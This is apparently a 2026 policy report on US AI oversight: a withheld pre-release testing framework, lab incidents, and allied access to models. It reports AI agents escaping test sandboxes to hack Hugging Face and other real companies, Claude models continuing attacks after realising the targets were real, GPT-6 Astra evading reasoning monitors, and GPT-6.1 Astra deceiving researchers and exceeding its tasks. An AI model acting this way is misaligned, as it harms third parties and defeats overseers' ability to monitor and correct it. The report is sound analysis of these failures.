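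On October 30 the government refused to release anything from the 30 records it had found on the narrower list of documents that the two sides had settled on. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* says the refusal came despite an agreement reached in September. The government did have to describe what it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's account of that index gives the clearest official picture so far:

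| Record | Pages | Date in 2026 | Main reasons for withholding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework itself | 7 | July 31 | National security, a cybersecurity law, internal deliberations |
| A draft executive order that discusses legal authority | 7 | May 24 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about cleared partners | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | National security, a cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

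The case for protecting the 28 messages is fairly strong. The government says it identified the partners from customer lists the companies had sent it in confidence. If the list were published, hackers would also know whose accounts to steal if they wanted an unreleased model.

The need to keep the whole framework secret is less clear. The government says that disclosure could do "grave damage" to national security, but the national security exemption protects only classified information, and in August an official talked about the framework as though it were unclassified. Officials may have classified all or part of it since. Even so, they could publish the framework's procedures without revealing the tests or the threshold, which are in a separate process that the order already makes secret.

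The index also shows that officials had been clearing partners for five weeks before the framework was finished. Over the 12 weeks it covers, they sent more than two clearance messages a week, so the clearances were routine rather than a response to one alarming model. The government cited the unsigned May draft as the legal basis but withheld the draft. The signed order cites only the president's general authority under the Constitution and the laws.

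### CAISI stops publishing

The public might have learned something about the models from CAISI's results, even with the framework secret. In June, however, The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies carried out the new order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the Journal's report, and ABC News also reported the halt.

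A short pause in publishing could have been sensible, because releasing a model's hacking scores in June might have revealed something about a classified threshold that the NSA was still setting. That reason became weaker once the threshold was due in August, and it never applied well to tests of other dangers. CAISI did publish a chemistry benchmark with Scale AI under its new name, but that study did not tell the public whether a particular new model was safe to release.

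The pause also made it harder to check companies' claims, such as Anthropic's account of what CAISI thought of Fable 5's safeguards. UK AISI, by contrast, published its pre-release findings on GPT-6 Astra, including unflattering ones, within weeks of the launch.

### Open-weight and Chinese models

The framework leaves out open-weight models, including the best Chinese ones. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source who said the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which is no incentive for a laboratory in Beijing. Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, said it was never meant for models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen.

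That explains why the framework can't reach Chinese developers, but not why it exempts American open-weight models. A check before release matters more for open weights, because nobody can recall them. Yet under the framework as reported, an American company could avoid a 30-day review by releasing its model's weights. Few companies would do this just to save a month, because they would lose most of the income from selling access.

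The administration had reasons to be cautious. Open models let small firms and universities work without depending on a few large companies. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that officials seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition. Nvidia, which sells chips to users of open models, had staff at the August briefings, and its chief executive had met Trump and Lutnick the week before. Some open-weight developers did not welcome the exemption because they could not tell whether they were allowed to submit a model voluntarily.

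Officials have considered dealing with Chinese models separately. One proposal would have let American companies host them only if they could guarantee security and accept liability for any breach. Another would have put Chinese developers on the Entity List, which bars American companies from supplying a foreign firm without a licence. The administration has also complained about Chinese developers copying American models through distillation. Neither proposal would have required testing Chinese models before Americans download them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a White House adviser under Biden, thought this gap might help Chinese open-source companies.

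### Later launches

Google said on July 21 that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Much less information is public about how individual models went through review after that date.

OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a much stronger model, on September 3, a month after the framework was finished. The card names UK AISI and the non-profit Apollo Research as outside testers of the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends. The government kept sending messages clearing partners until two weeks after that date, so its system was evidently still operating, but the index does not name the models or the companies. The public therefore does not know whether officials designated GPT-6 Astra a covered model, how long they had it, or whether they asked for changes.

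Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, too late for the index. It succeeds a model that the government had taken off the market five months earlier, so the public has an interest in knowing whether federal testers examined it and what they concluded. No official account of such a review has appeared.

The framework was still unpublished when CBS News asked about it on September 10 and when Conner (2026) examined it in *The Many Open Questions* on October 13. TechRadar reported that Protect Democracy had asked for an injunction against withholding any unclassified records, but Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the government's reasons by November 6. No public version of the framework is known to have appeared since.

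## July to December 2026: incidents and decisions before release

The June order and the August framework both count the government's 30 days back from a release. But a model can do harm long before then, while its developer is training it, testing it or using it internally. On June 26, 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies that the government had approved. The same day, AI agents in one of OpenAI's internal tests took administrator control of a server on its research network. Two weeks later, agents in the same kind of test broke into another company.

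### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a flaw in a program into a working attack. The agents worked in sandboxes, closed computer environments meant to keep them off the internet. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents stuck on these looked for answers elsewhere. They got onto the internet, passed information to one another, and guessed that the answers might be on Hugging Face, where developers store and share AI models and data.

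Between July 11 and 13, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of its code, according to OpenAI's August technical report. They also got into accounts on four other services. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release, about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of this. Sol, which had gone on general sale on July 9, played a smaller part. Neither model had the safeguards used in the customer versions, because OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability.

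Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that when Hugging Face announced this on July 16, it knew that an AI agent was responsible but not whose agent it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On July 19 a security alert led OpenAI to its agents' activity inside its network, and on July 20 the two companies found that they were investigating the same stolen credentials. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

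OpenAI could have acted much sooner. Its paper *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet in late May. On June 27 another alert led security staff to the hacking test, and the staff on call advised that OpenAI did not need to stop it. A week later the agents' activity crashed the server. OpenAI secured the server and restarted the tests on July 7, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. The people leading the July response had not understood the significance of the agents' messages. The June 27 decision harmed Hugging Face, which did not know about it.

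Governments also learned of the incidents late. A European Commission official told reporters on July 31 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission of their incidents before going public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. Since OpenAI only made the connection on July 20, the Commission had about a day's notice of OpenAI's incident. Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026) cites a White House official as saying that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been briefed by July 23. Nothing public suggests that any government knew of the warnings in May and June.

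OpenAI then paused some training of models it planned to release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It now requires automatic monitoring of a model's written reasoning in every test where a model as capable as Sol can use tools. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. OpenAI had similar monitoring in July but had not switched it on for these tests.

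### Anthropic searches its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs for similar cases. It found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access. The internet was available because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment.

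Three models were involved. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, attacked a company whose web address matched the name of the test's fictional target, and accessed several hundred rows of the company's data. It recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but carried on. Mythos 5, which Anthropic has given only to selected organisations, put a malicious software package on a public site for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran the package, including one at a security firm, and the model used that firm's credentials to get further into its systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

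Anthropic began its search on July 23 and halted all its hacking tests the same day. It notified the victims on July 27 and the public on July 30. The two organisations it had managed to reach by then had not noticed the intrusions. The earliest intrusions dated from April, so a Claude model had already hacked a real organisation without Anthropic's knowledge when the Commerce Department took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June over a jailbreak that a customer might use.

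Anthropic calls these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because the models did roughly what they were told to do in the test while mistaken about where they were. This explanation is fair for the research model, but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after realising its mistake, and only partly convincing for Mythos 5. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then decided on poor evidence that it was still in a simulation. Anthropic accepts that this fell short of how it wants Claude to behave. It has promised to monitor test records continuously and check the firms that supply its tests more strictly.

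### Why a review before release would not have caught this

OpenAI's first statement described the research model as "pre-release", which suggested that federal reviewers would have seen it eventually. A week later, OpenAI (2026) clarified that it was an internal prototype "never intended for public release". The government's 30-day period under the June order would therefore never have started.

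Reviewing the model might not have been enough anyway. Government scientists who test a model in their own secure facility learn what it can do, but not whether the developer can contain it. Sol had just been through weeks of government scrutiny when its agents joined the intrusion. To catch the problem, someone would have had to examine OpenAI's research network, the alerts it produced and the rules for stopping a test. The United States already does something like this for dangerous pathogens by registering and inspecting laboratories that keep them, whether or not those laboratories sell anything.

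Reviewing every internal model would overwhelm a small agency like CAISI and slow down research, because developers train many experimental versions, most of them harmless. It might also discourage tests like ExploitGym, which developers can use to learn how dangerous a model is before customers get it. But a capability threshold would exclude most experiments, and inspectors could check a test environment once without approving every test. OpenAI now requires its most capable models to pass an alignment evaluation before its own staff may use them, so a government could require a similar check.

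Internal use can be riskier than testing because staff give the model real work. An agent that writes a company's code may need access to the company's servers and to the systems that train its next model, so it could misbehave there without first escaping from a sandbox.

The White House finished its framework less than two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. But the framework has no public standard for reporting incidents, and state laws did not cover what happened at Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

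### OpenAI releases a model it rates "Critical"

On September 3, eight days after publishing its full account of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) said the model was the company's first to reach the "Critical" level for hacking. This means that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

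The level comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which defines in advance how much ability in fields such as hacking and biology would create a severe risk. Staff test a model with its safeguards off and compare the results with the definition. Under the April 2025 version, a model rated "High" needs adequate safeguards before it goes on sale. OpenAI can also release a model at the higher "Critical" level, but that model needs adequate safeguards during development as well.

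Under the same version of the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they appoint, then decides, and OpenAI's board can reverse the decision. The framework gives no one outside OpenAI authority over the outcome. Officials who disagreed would have to persuade the company or find a law to use, as Commerce did against Anthropic in June.

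The rating looks well founded. On ExploitGym, Astra succeeded 42.4 percent of the time, compared with 30.3 percent for Sol. Expert testers found that Astra, without its safeguards, could use unknown flaws to run its own code in browsers that their makers had specially protected. It is harder to judge whether the safeguards are enough to make such a model safe to sell.

OpenAI put more emphasis on limiting what customers could do with Astra than on limiting who could use it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model will review and patch code but refuses more advanced work, such as writing a demonstration attack for a flaw. OpenAI planned to relax these limits later for defenders through a programme called Daybreak. A small group of organisations got Astra first, and all paying ChatGPT customers were due to get it within days. By comparison, GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had rated below Critical,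 spent 13 days in limited release.

To show that it had learned from the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a very hard or impossible hacking task and records whether the model goes beyond the authorised target. Without production safeguards, Sol did so 48 percent of the time and Astra never did. This result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test after studying one incident, and the next may be different. Astra also carried out unauthorised attacks in UK AISI's simulations.

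Astra also makes it harder for OpenAI to rely on its main remedy since July, monitoring what its models write as they reason. In OpenAI's tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to write down anything incriminating, and it sometimes evaded the monitors when told to. OpenAI says it saw evasion mostly under such instructions, and that Astra breaks safety rules less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This probably means that Astra behaved better, though a model that reveals less of its reasoning might also receive fewer flags.

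### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to follow Astra with an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On September 28 the company confirmed that it would not release the model because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The Wall Street Journal had learned that the model disobeyed instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarises that report and adds that the company had expected the model to be much better at working without human help.

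OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it failed tests of whether it stays within its instructions. The Critical rating measures something different, which is how much damage a model could do. OpenAI had released the previous model, which was extremely capable of hacking, because it thought the model would behave and the safeguards would hold. Treating the two risks separately is sensible, provided that the behaviour tests are reliable.

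A company that cancels a model's release can still use the model internally. OpenAI's announcement was about release to customers. Under the framework, developers are asked to submit models that are close to release, so the review could miss a model that its developer considers too unsafe to sell.

### What an outsider could verify

| Case | What outsiders can check | What they must take on trust |
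|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | Hugging Face has its own records, and two outside groups studied the agents' behaviour | How OpenAI handled the warnings in May and June |
| Anthropic's three intrusions | The victims can examine their own systems | That the other test runs contained no further intrusions |
| GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating | Customers can test the version on sale, and outside testers have published findings | Most results from the model without safeguards, and the judgement that the safeguards were sufficient |
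| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI did not put the model on sale | Which tests it failed, how badly, and whether staff still use it |

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion went further than most. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, examine the agents' behaviour and publish their own report. But the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, complained in a letter that the investigators had six days of supervised access, did not see all the models' output, and could study only activity from June 26 to July 13. Those dates exclude the late-May sightings and the week in which OpenAI traced the agents. The investigators warned that their analysis, which relied partly on AI, might contain errors.

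Casar and other members of Congress wanted OpenAI to release the logs. In a separate letter of July 31, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked for a briefing and criticised the company for apparently failing to notice the attack as it happened. As members of the minority party, they could not compel the company to answer.

### Does this show that self-restraint works?

The companies' defenders can cite much of what happened in this period. Anthropic reported intrusions a week after it started looking, and the victims it had reached had not known about them. OpenAI delayed its research, published embarrassing details of its own mistakes and gave up a product weeks before launch. No federal regulator ordered any of this, and one would probably have taken longer. OpenAI's staff also understood GPT-6.1 Astra better than an official would have after 30 days with it.

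The reply is that these decisions were voluntary, and that the public sees only the restraint companies disclose. OpenAI may have stopped other models that nobody has heard of, or released some despite similar doubts. It cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September, but had let the ExploitGym run continue in June. OpenAI also sets its own requirements, and the 2025 version of its framework allows it to adjust them if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, which is when restraint would put it at the greatest competitive disadvantage.

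The September cancellation was only a moderate setback for OpenAI, which already had GPT-6 Astra on sale and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A company with no comparable product and a competitor about to launch one would find it much harder to cancel. The July disclosures also came about partly because Hugging Face had announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Anthropic then searched its records because of what OpenAI published. OpenAI would probably have warned Hugging Face anyway after finding its credentials, but it is less certain that the public would have heard about the break-in.

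These cases are good evidence that developers will sometimes accept a loss for safety. The evidence that they will do so reliably is weak, because outsiders can't count the times they didn't.

### The European Commission asks questions

The European Union's AI Act might make the companies answer. It requires companies that build the most advanced models to identify the dangers those models create and take steps to limit them. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models and seek fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide sales. The Next Web reported that the unit using these powers had 36 people.

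OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the office documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in October that its first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

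On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was studying the replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had entered any organisations based in the EU.

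The companies' best defence may be an exemption for research. Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market or into service. The European Commission's guidance also exempts research and development before release. On a plain reading, this protects OpenAI's research model, since the company was testing it and never sold it. Some lawyers told Euronews in October that the exemption covers both companies' incidents.

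People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act's wording gives this some support, because the duty to reduce risks covers risks from developing a model as well as from selling or using it. A simpler argument for the Commission is that OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol are hard to describe as testing before release, because the model had gone on general sale two days before the intrusion into Hugging Face began. OpenAI could answer that Sol played a minor part.

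Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models, argues more broadly that the Act applies once a developer puts a system to use inside the company. If so, a company could not avoid the law by keeping a powerful model for its own staff. But the argument applies more clearly to a model that writes the company's code than to one taking a hacking test. The Act also denies the exemption to testing in real-world conditions, but this is unlikely to help the Commission, because the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose and these intrusions were accidents.

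Another difficulty is that the known intrusions all happened before August 2, when the Commission gained the power to enforce duties the companies already had under the Act. The Commission may find it easier to act on how the companies have managed their risks since then. Even if the exemption protects the tests themselves, the Commission can fine a company that gives false answers to the formal requests.

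## June to December 2026: allied testers and users abroad

The European Commission can rely on a law when it questions OpenAI and Anthropic. Britain has no such law, so its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) needs the developers' agreement to test American models. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until American officials had tested them. Foreign companies and security agencies had already seen in June how quickly the US government could cut off their access.

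### What another government gains from early access

A government that learns what a hacking model can do before criminals get it has time to protect its own systems. After testing Mythos Preview in April, UK AISI recommended regular patching, strong access controls, secure configurations and thorough logging. It also published advice for defenders with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, as The Decoder reported. These measures don't require advanced AI, but a health service with thousands of old machines may need months to implement them.

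Early access also lets officials check a developer's claims. In OpenAI's test, GPT-6 Astra never went beyond the target it was authorised to attack. UK AISI ran different simulations and found that Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks reach a target through software it relies on. Both results may be right, since models behave differently in different settings, but a customer who had read only OpenAI's result would have been too confident that Astra would stay within its authorised target.

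Such results go out of date quickly. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks a model could finish alone was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even that trend. At the February rate, task length more than doubles in six months, so a government that has to wait for the public release is planning its defences around an older, weaker model.

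### What UK AISI had tested

UK AISI had begun testing models before their release by February 2024, according to its own list of its work. That April it agreed with its American counterpart, now called CAISI, to test models jointly and share access to them. The two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release late that year. In 2025 the British institute examined an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5 for signs that it might act against its users' intentions, and signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind. It tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in spring 2026.

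The institute has no power to delay a release, so its influence depends on how useful it is to developers and on what it publishes. It has also worked well with the Americans. In July 2026, while CAISI's public reports on American models were on hold, the institute and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

Letting another organisation test a dangerous model creates risks too. On August 4 UK AISI disclosed that one of its tests had gone wrong. It had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network, with the model's cyber safeguards off and internet access deliberately left on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute left internet access on as standard practice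 at the time but has since stopped doing so.

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed similar failures that summer, so the incident doesn't show that British testers were less careful than the developers. It would still have been a fair reason for Washington to ask how foreign testers contain the models they receive, but the official who explained the White House's intervention gave a different reason.

### The September request

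In early September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations. The Financial Times reported that UK AISI had not received it, and *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) called this the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute before a release. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to bring in foreign partners as quickly as possible. Britain's Cabinet Office said only that the institute continued to work closely with developers, including Anthropic.

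Politico's Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported on September 24 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. Their sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

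The senior official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before developers shared the models with partners, and that it could go first "because they're American companies". Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. The White House did not respond to either publication. Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute did not have Anthropic's model.

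The official also said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on September 3, so either American officials had finished with Astra first or the policy was less consistent than the official suggested.

A government can reasonably want the first look at a model built in its own country, but testing in sequence can leave the second tester with no time. Suppose OpenAI finishes a model on September 1 and plans to release it on October 1. If American reviewers take the full 30 days that the June order allows, British testers get the model about when the first customers do. If both governments test at once, as they did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, each has a month and neither delays the other. Officials did not explain publicly why joint testing would no longer work.

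The request would also have reduced what the public could learn. According to Gizmodo, The Wall Street Journal had named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross among the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing its reports. His office was now asking developers to delay the other government tester, which did publish. The office may have had reasons unrelated to publicity, but developers would have faced less outside checking before a launch.

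On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, so developers could again give UK AISI their models before release. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The Telegraph credited the reversal to private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and said that access also covered Google DeepMind's models. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) summarises the Telegraph's report.

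Butcher describes the original message as an order, whereas Politico called it a request. After Anthropic's experience in June, the difference matters less than it might seem. The public learned of the decision and its reversal mainly from unnamed officials and newspaper reports. A British minister could object only in private, and the US government owed Britain no explanation.

UK AISI had resumed testing Anthropic's models before release by the time Mythos 5.2 came out in November. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on December 2, reports that an unreleased version of the model considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so this finding affects how far anyone should rely on behaviour tests, including Anthropic's own.

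### How foreign defenders lost access

Before June, Anthropic had named only American partners for its strongest hacking model, though British intelligence had access through UK AISI. On June 2, Anthropic made its first large expansion of access abroad, to organisations in more than 15 countries. It also offered access to the European Union after weeks of negotiation, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

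For most of those partners, Anthropic said an attack could affect more than 100 million people. That measure favours multinational suppliers and organisations in large countries. Singapore has about six million inhabitants and Sweden fewer than eleven million, so the operator of either country's power grid would fall far short of it, however badly an attack would hurt the grid's users. The figure was not a formal entry requirement, but a foreign government with a different view of what was critical had no published way to nominate a partner.

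The Commerce Department's June order ended the EU's access within days of the offer. When Mythos 5 returned two weeks later, only selected American organisations could use it. Fable 5 soon returned worldwide, but its classifiers made it a poor substitute for Mythos 5 in security work. Foreign partners were still waiting for Mythos 5 at that point, and in September Anthropic again limited its newest model, Mythos 5.1, to Americans.

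Commey's model of head starts gives a rough estimate of how much such a delay reduces defenders' chances of being ready in time. In one scenario, the public release is six months away, defenders need three months on average, and attackers find another route at Commey's baseline rate. American defenders who start at once are ready in time in about 74 percent of cases. Allied defenders who start three months later are ready in time in only about 45 percent, because they have half as long and attackers may find another route while they wait.

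Allies still benefit when American companies use the model to fix products sold worldwide. But software that only one country uses, such as a national tax system, may not be checked for flaws unless someone in that country has the model.

The June order mostly showed foreign businesses how dependent they were. They lost Fable 5 without warning and, as *Sovereign by necessity?* points out, had no remedy under their contracts. A company can usually protect itself by keeping a second supplier ready, but this helps less when the same government can restrict both. Chatham House argues that repeated policy changes confused markets and weakened the cooperation allies would need in a shared emergency.

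The US government had some reason to be cautious, because more partners mean more accounts to steal and American investigators have less power over foreign companies. However, Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's former chief scientist, told The Guardian that the developers' own security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. If he is right, limiting customers to Americans does not remove the largest risk, which is theft from the developers themselves.

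### Should allies build their own models?

The June order strengthened the case for what politicians call sovereign AI, meaning systems that no foreign government can switch off. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, reports that companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK plan to design Britain's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". The European Commission has proposed a law to expand the computing infrastructure such models need.

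Staying at the frontier is much harder than building one good model. *Sovereign by necessity?* estimates that the cost of leading models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. If a training run cost $300 million today, a frontier run three years later would cost between $2.4 billion and $12.9 billion. That excludes failed experiments and the cost of hiring staff away from companies that pay extremely well. The United States and China also control about 90 percent of the computing power for frontier systems. An ally that built its own data centres would probably fill them with American chips, and could still need an American licence to buy more.

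A national model would protect a country against losing access, but not against attacks by people using other models. Its value also depends on what the country could use instead. UK AISI found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A government that downloads such a model has a permanent copy without paying to train it.

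The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 gives a closer look at that fallback:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Strongest American closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a 32-step simulated company network | 17 steps | 28.5 steps |
| Complete takeovers of that network in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |
| Browser-engine flaws, out of 41, where the model managed to run its own code | 0 | 20 on average |

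The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would get less help from those models than the table suggests. Kimi K3 would be useful for checking a weakly defended network, but it is far behind on the difficult attacks that worry governments most. A British model that took two years to build would have to beat the models Britain could download by then.

A country has good reasons to want more than a downloaded Chinese model. Its defence ministry may fear hidden weaknesses in the model, and Washington could press allies to stop using it. A country could also train its own model on secret material that it would never send abroad. These reasons support building a specialised model, or adapting an open one and checking it carefully, more than trying to match OpenAI. RUSI notes that Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen.

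Much of the protection a country needs also costs less than any of this. The AI-run attacks that investigators have documented so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimated that one full attempt at a simulated attack on a company, using the best public model at the time, cost about £65. Using a strong model costs far less than training one, so most allies have more to gain from secure access than from a model of their own.

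### What a guarantee of access would need

*Sovereign by necessity?* lists negotiated guarantees first, ahead of running models on domestic machines, keeping open-weight models in reserve and pooling resources with neighbouring countries. A useful guarantee would name the defenders it covers and require notice before a cut-off. It could also let them keep using an older version of a model while officials investigated the new one. Under such a guarantee, a power company abroad could have finished its scan in June with an earlier Mythos model instead of depending on the outcome of Anthropic's dispute with Commerce.

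RUSI asks who sets the levels of access, by what published criteria, and what an organisation can do if it is denied access. G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme in June, but RUSI reports that their meeting with Anthropic and other developers was inconclusive. A scheme limited to a few rich allies would not improve most countries' access and might push them toward Chinese models.

A company can't make such a promise on its own. Microsoft has pledged to go to court if any government orders it to suspend its European services, which may discourage a weakly justified order. But the company would still have to obey a valid order while the case continued. A promise from the US government would be worth more, though the 2024 agreement on joint testing did not prevent the September request. An agreement is more likely to last if both sides lose something by breaking it. Britain can offer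 skilled testers and its own intelligence, but a small country with neither would have less to bargain with.

For most allies, then, guaranteed access with an open-weight model in reserve looks like a better use of money than trying to build frontier models. The EU has a stronger case for trying because it could spread the cost over many countries, but it would still have to keep paying as each generation of models became more expensive.

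### Training on American models' answers

American officials also worry about what foreign customers do with the access they have. In an April 2026 memo, the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns against American AI companies. The memo was among the subjects of classified briefings that OpenAI and Anthropic gave House committee staff that month, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). On September 8 three US security agencies made the accusation formally. The Next Web reported that their advisory named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

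Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, is cheap compared with training from scratch. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $125,000 at the price Anthropic set for Mythos Preview's output. If the buyer spread those requests over 1,000 accounts, each would receive 1,000 answers, which could easily pass for ordinary business use. To catch this, a developer has to look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment details or long runs of similar questions, and check who its resellers' customers are.

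Those are commercial decisions, and they determine how much capability leaves the country. Strict checks reduce a developer's sales and irritate honest customers, while lax ones bring in revenue at first but may help a rival train a similar model and later give it away. The government can warn developers about a suspect company, but the developers hold the records that would show what the company asked their models.

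China denies wrongdoing. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the Americans in July. They are right that developers everywhere use it, and the practice is not in itself illegal. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models, so a Chinese company that did this could be breaking a contract without breaking the law.

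The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. American companies have an interest in the official's version because it makes their rivals' progress look borrowed and supports restrictions on them, while Chinese companies have the opposite interest. Kimi K3's results don't settle the matter, because a model could get halfway through a simulated network whether it learned partly from American models' answers or was trained independently.

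If the advisory is right about Moonshot, allies that keep Kimi K3 as a backup in case Washington cuts off their access to American models may be relying partly on abilities copied from those models. Tighter monitoring by OpenAI and Anthropic could then weaken future Chinese models and leave those allies with a worse substitute the next time Washington restricts access.

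## Laws in force and competing proposals for who should decide

In 2026, the US government pressured AI developers mostly through persuasion, government contracts and export law. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have laws written for frontier models, but only the EU's lets officials take a model off the market.

### What the laws require

*Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes and finds the same core duties in all of them. Developers assess what severe harm their models could do, reduce the risk, and publish a safety framework, sometimes with parts removed, explaining how they do both. The laws differ more on who must comply and what happens if they don't.

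| Law | Who has the main duties | What they must disclose | Largest penalty | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | A safety framework, a report with each new model, and serious incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | None |
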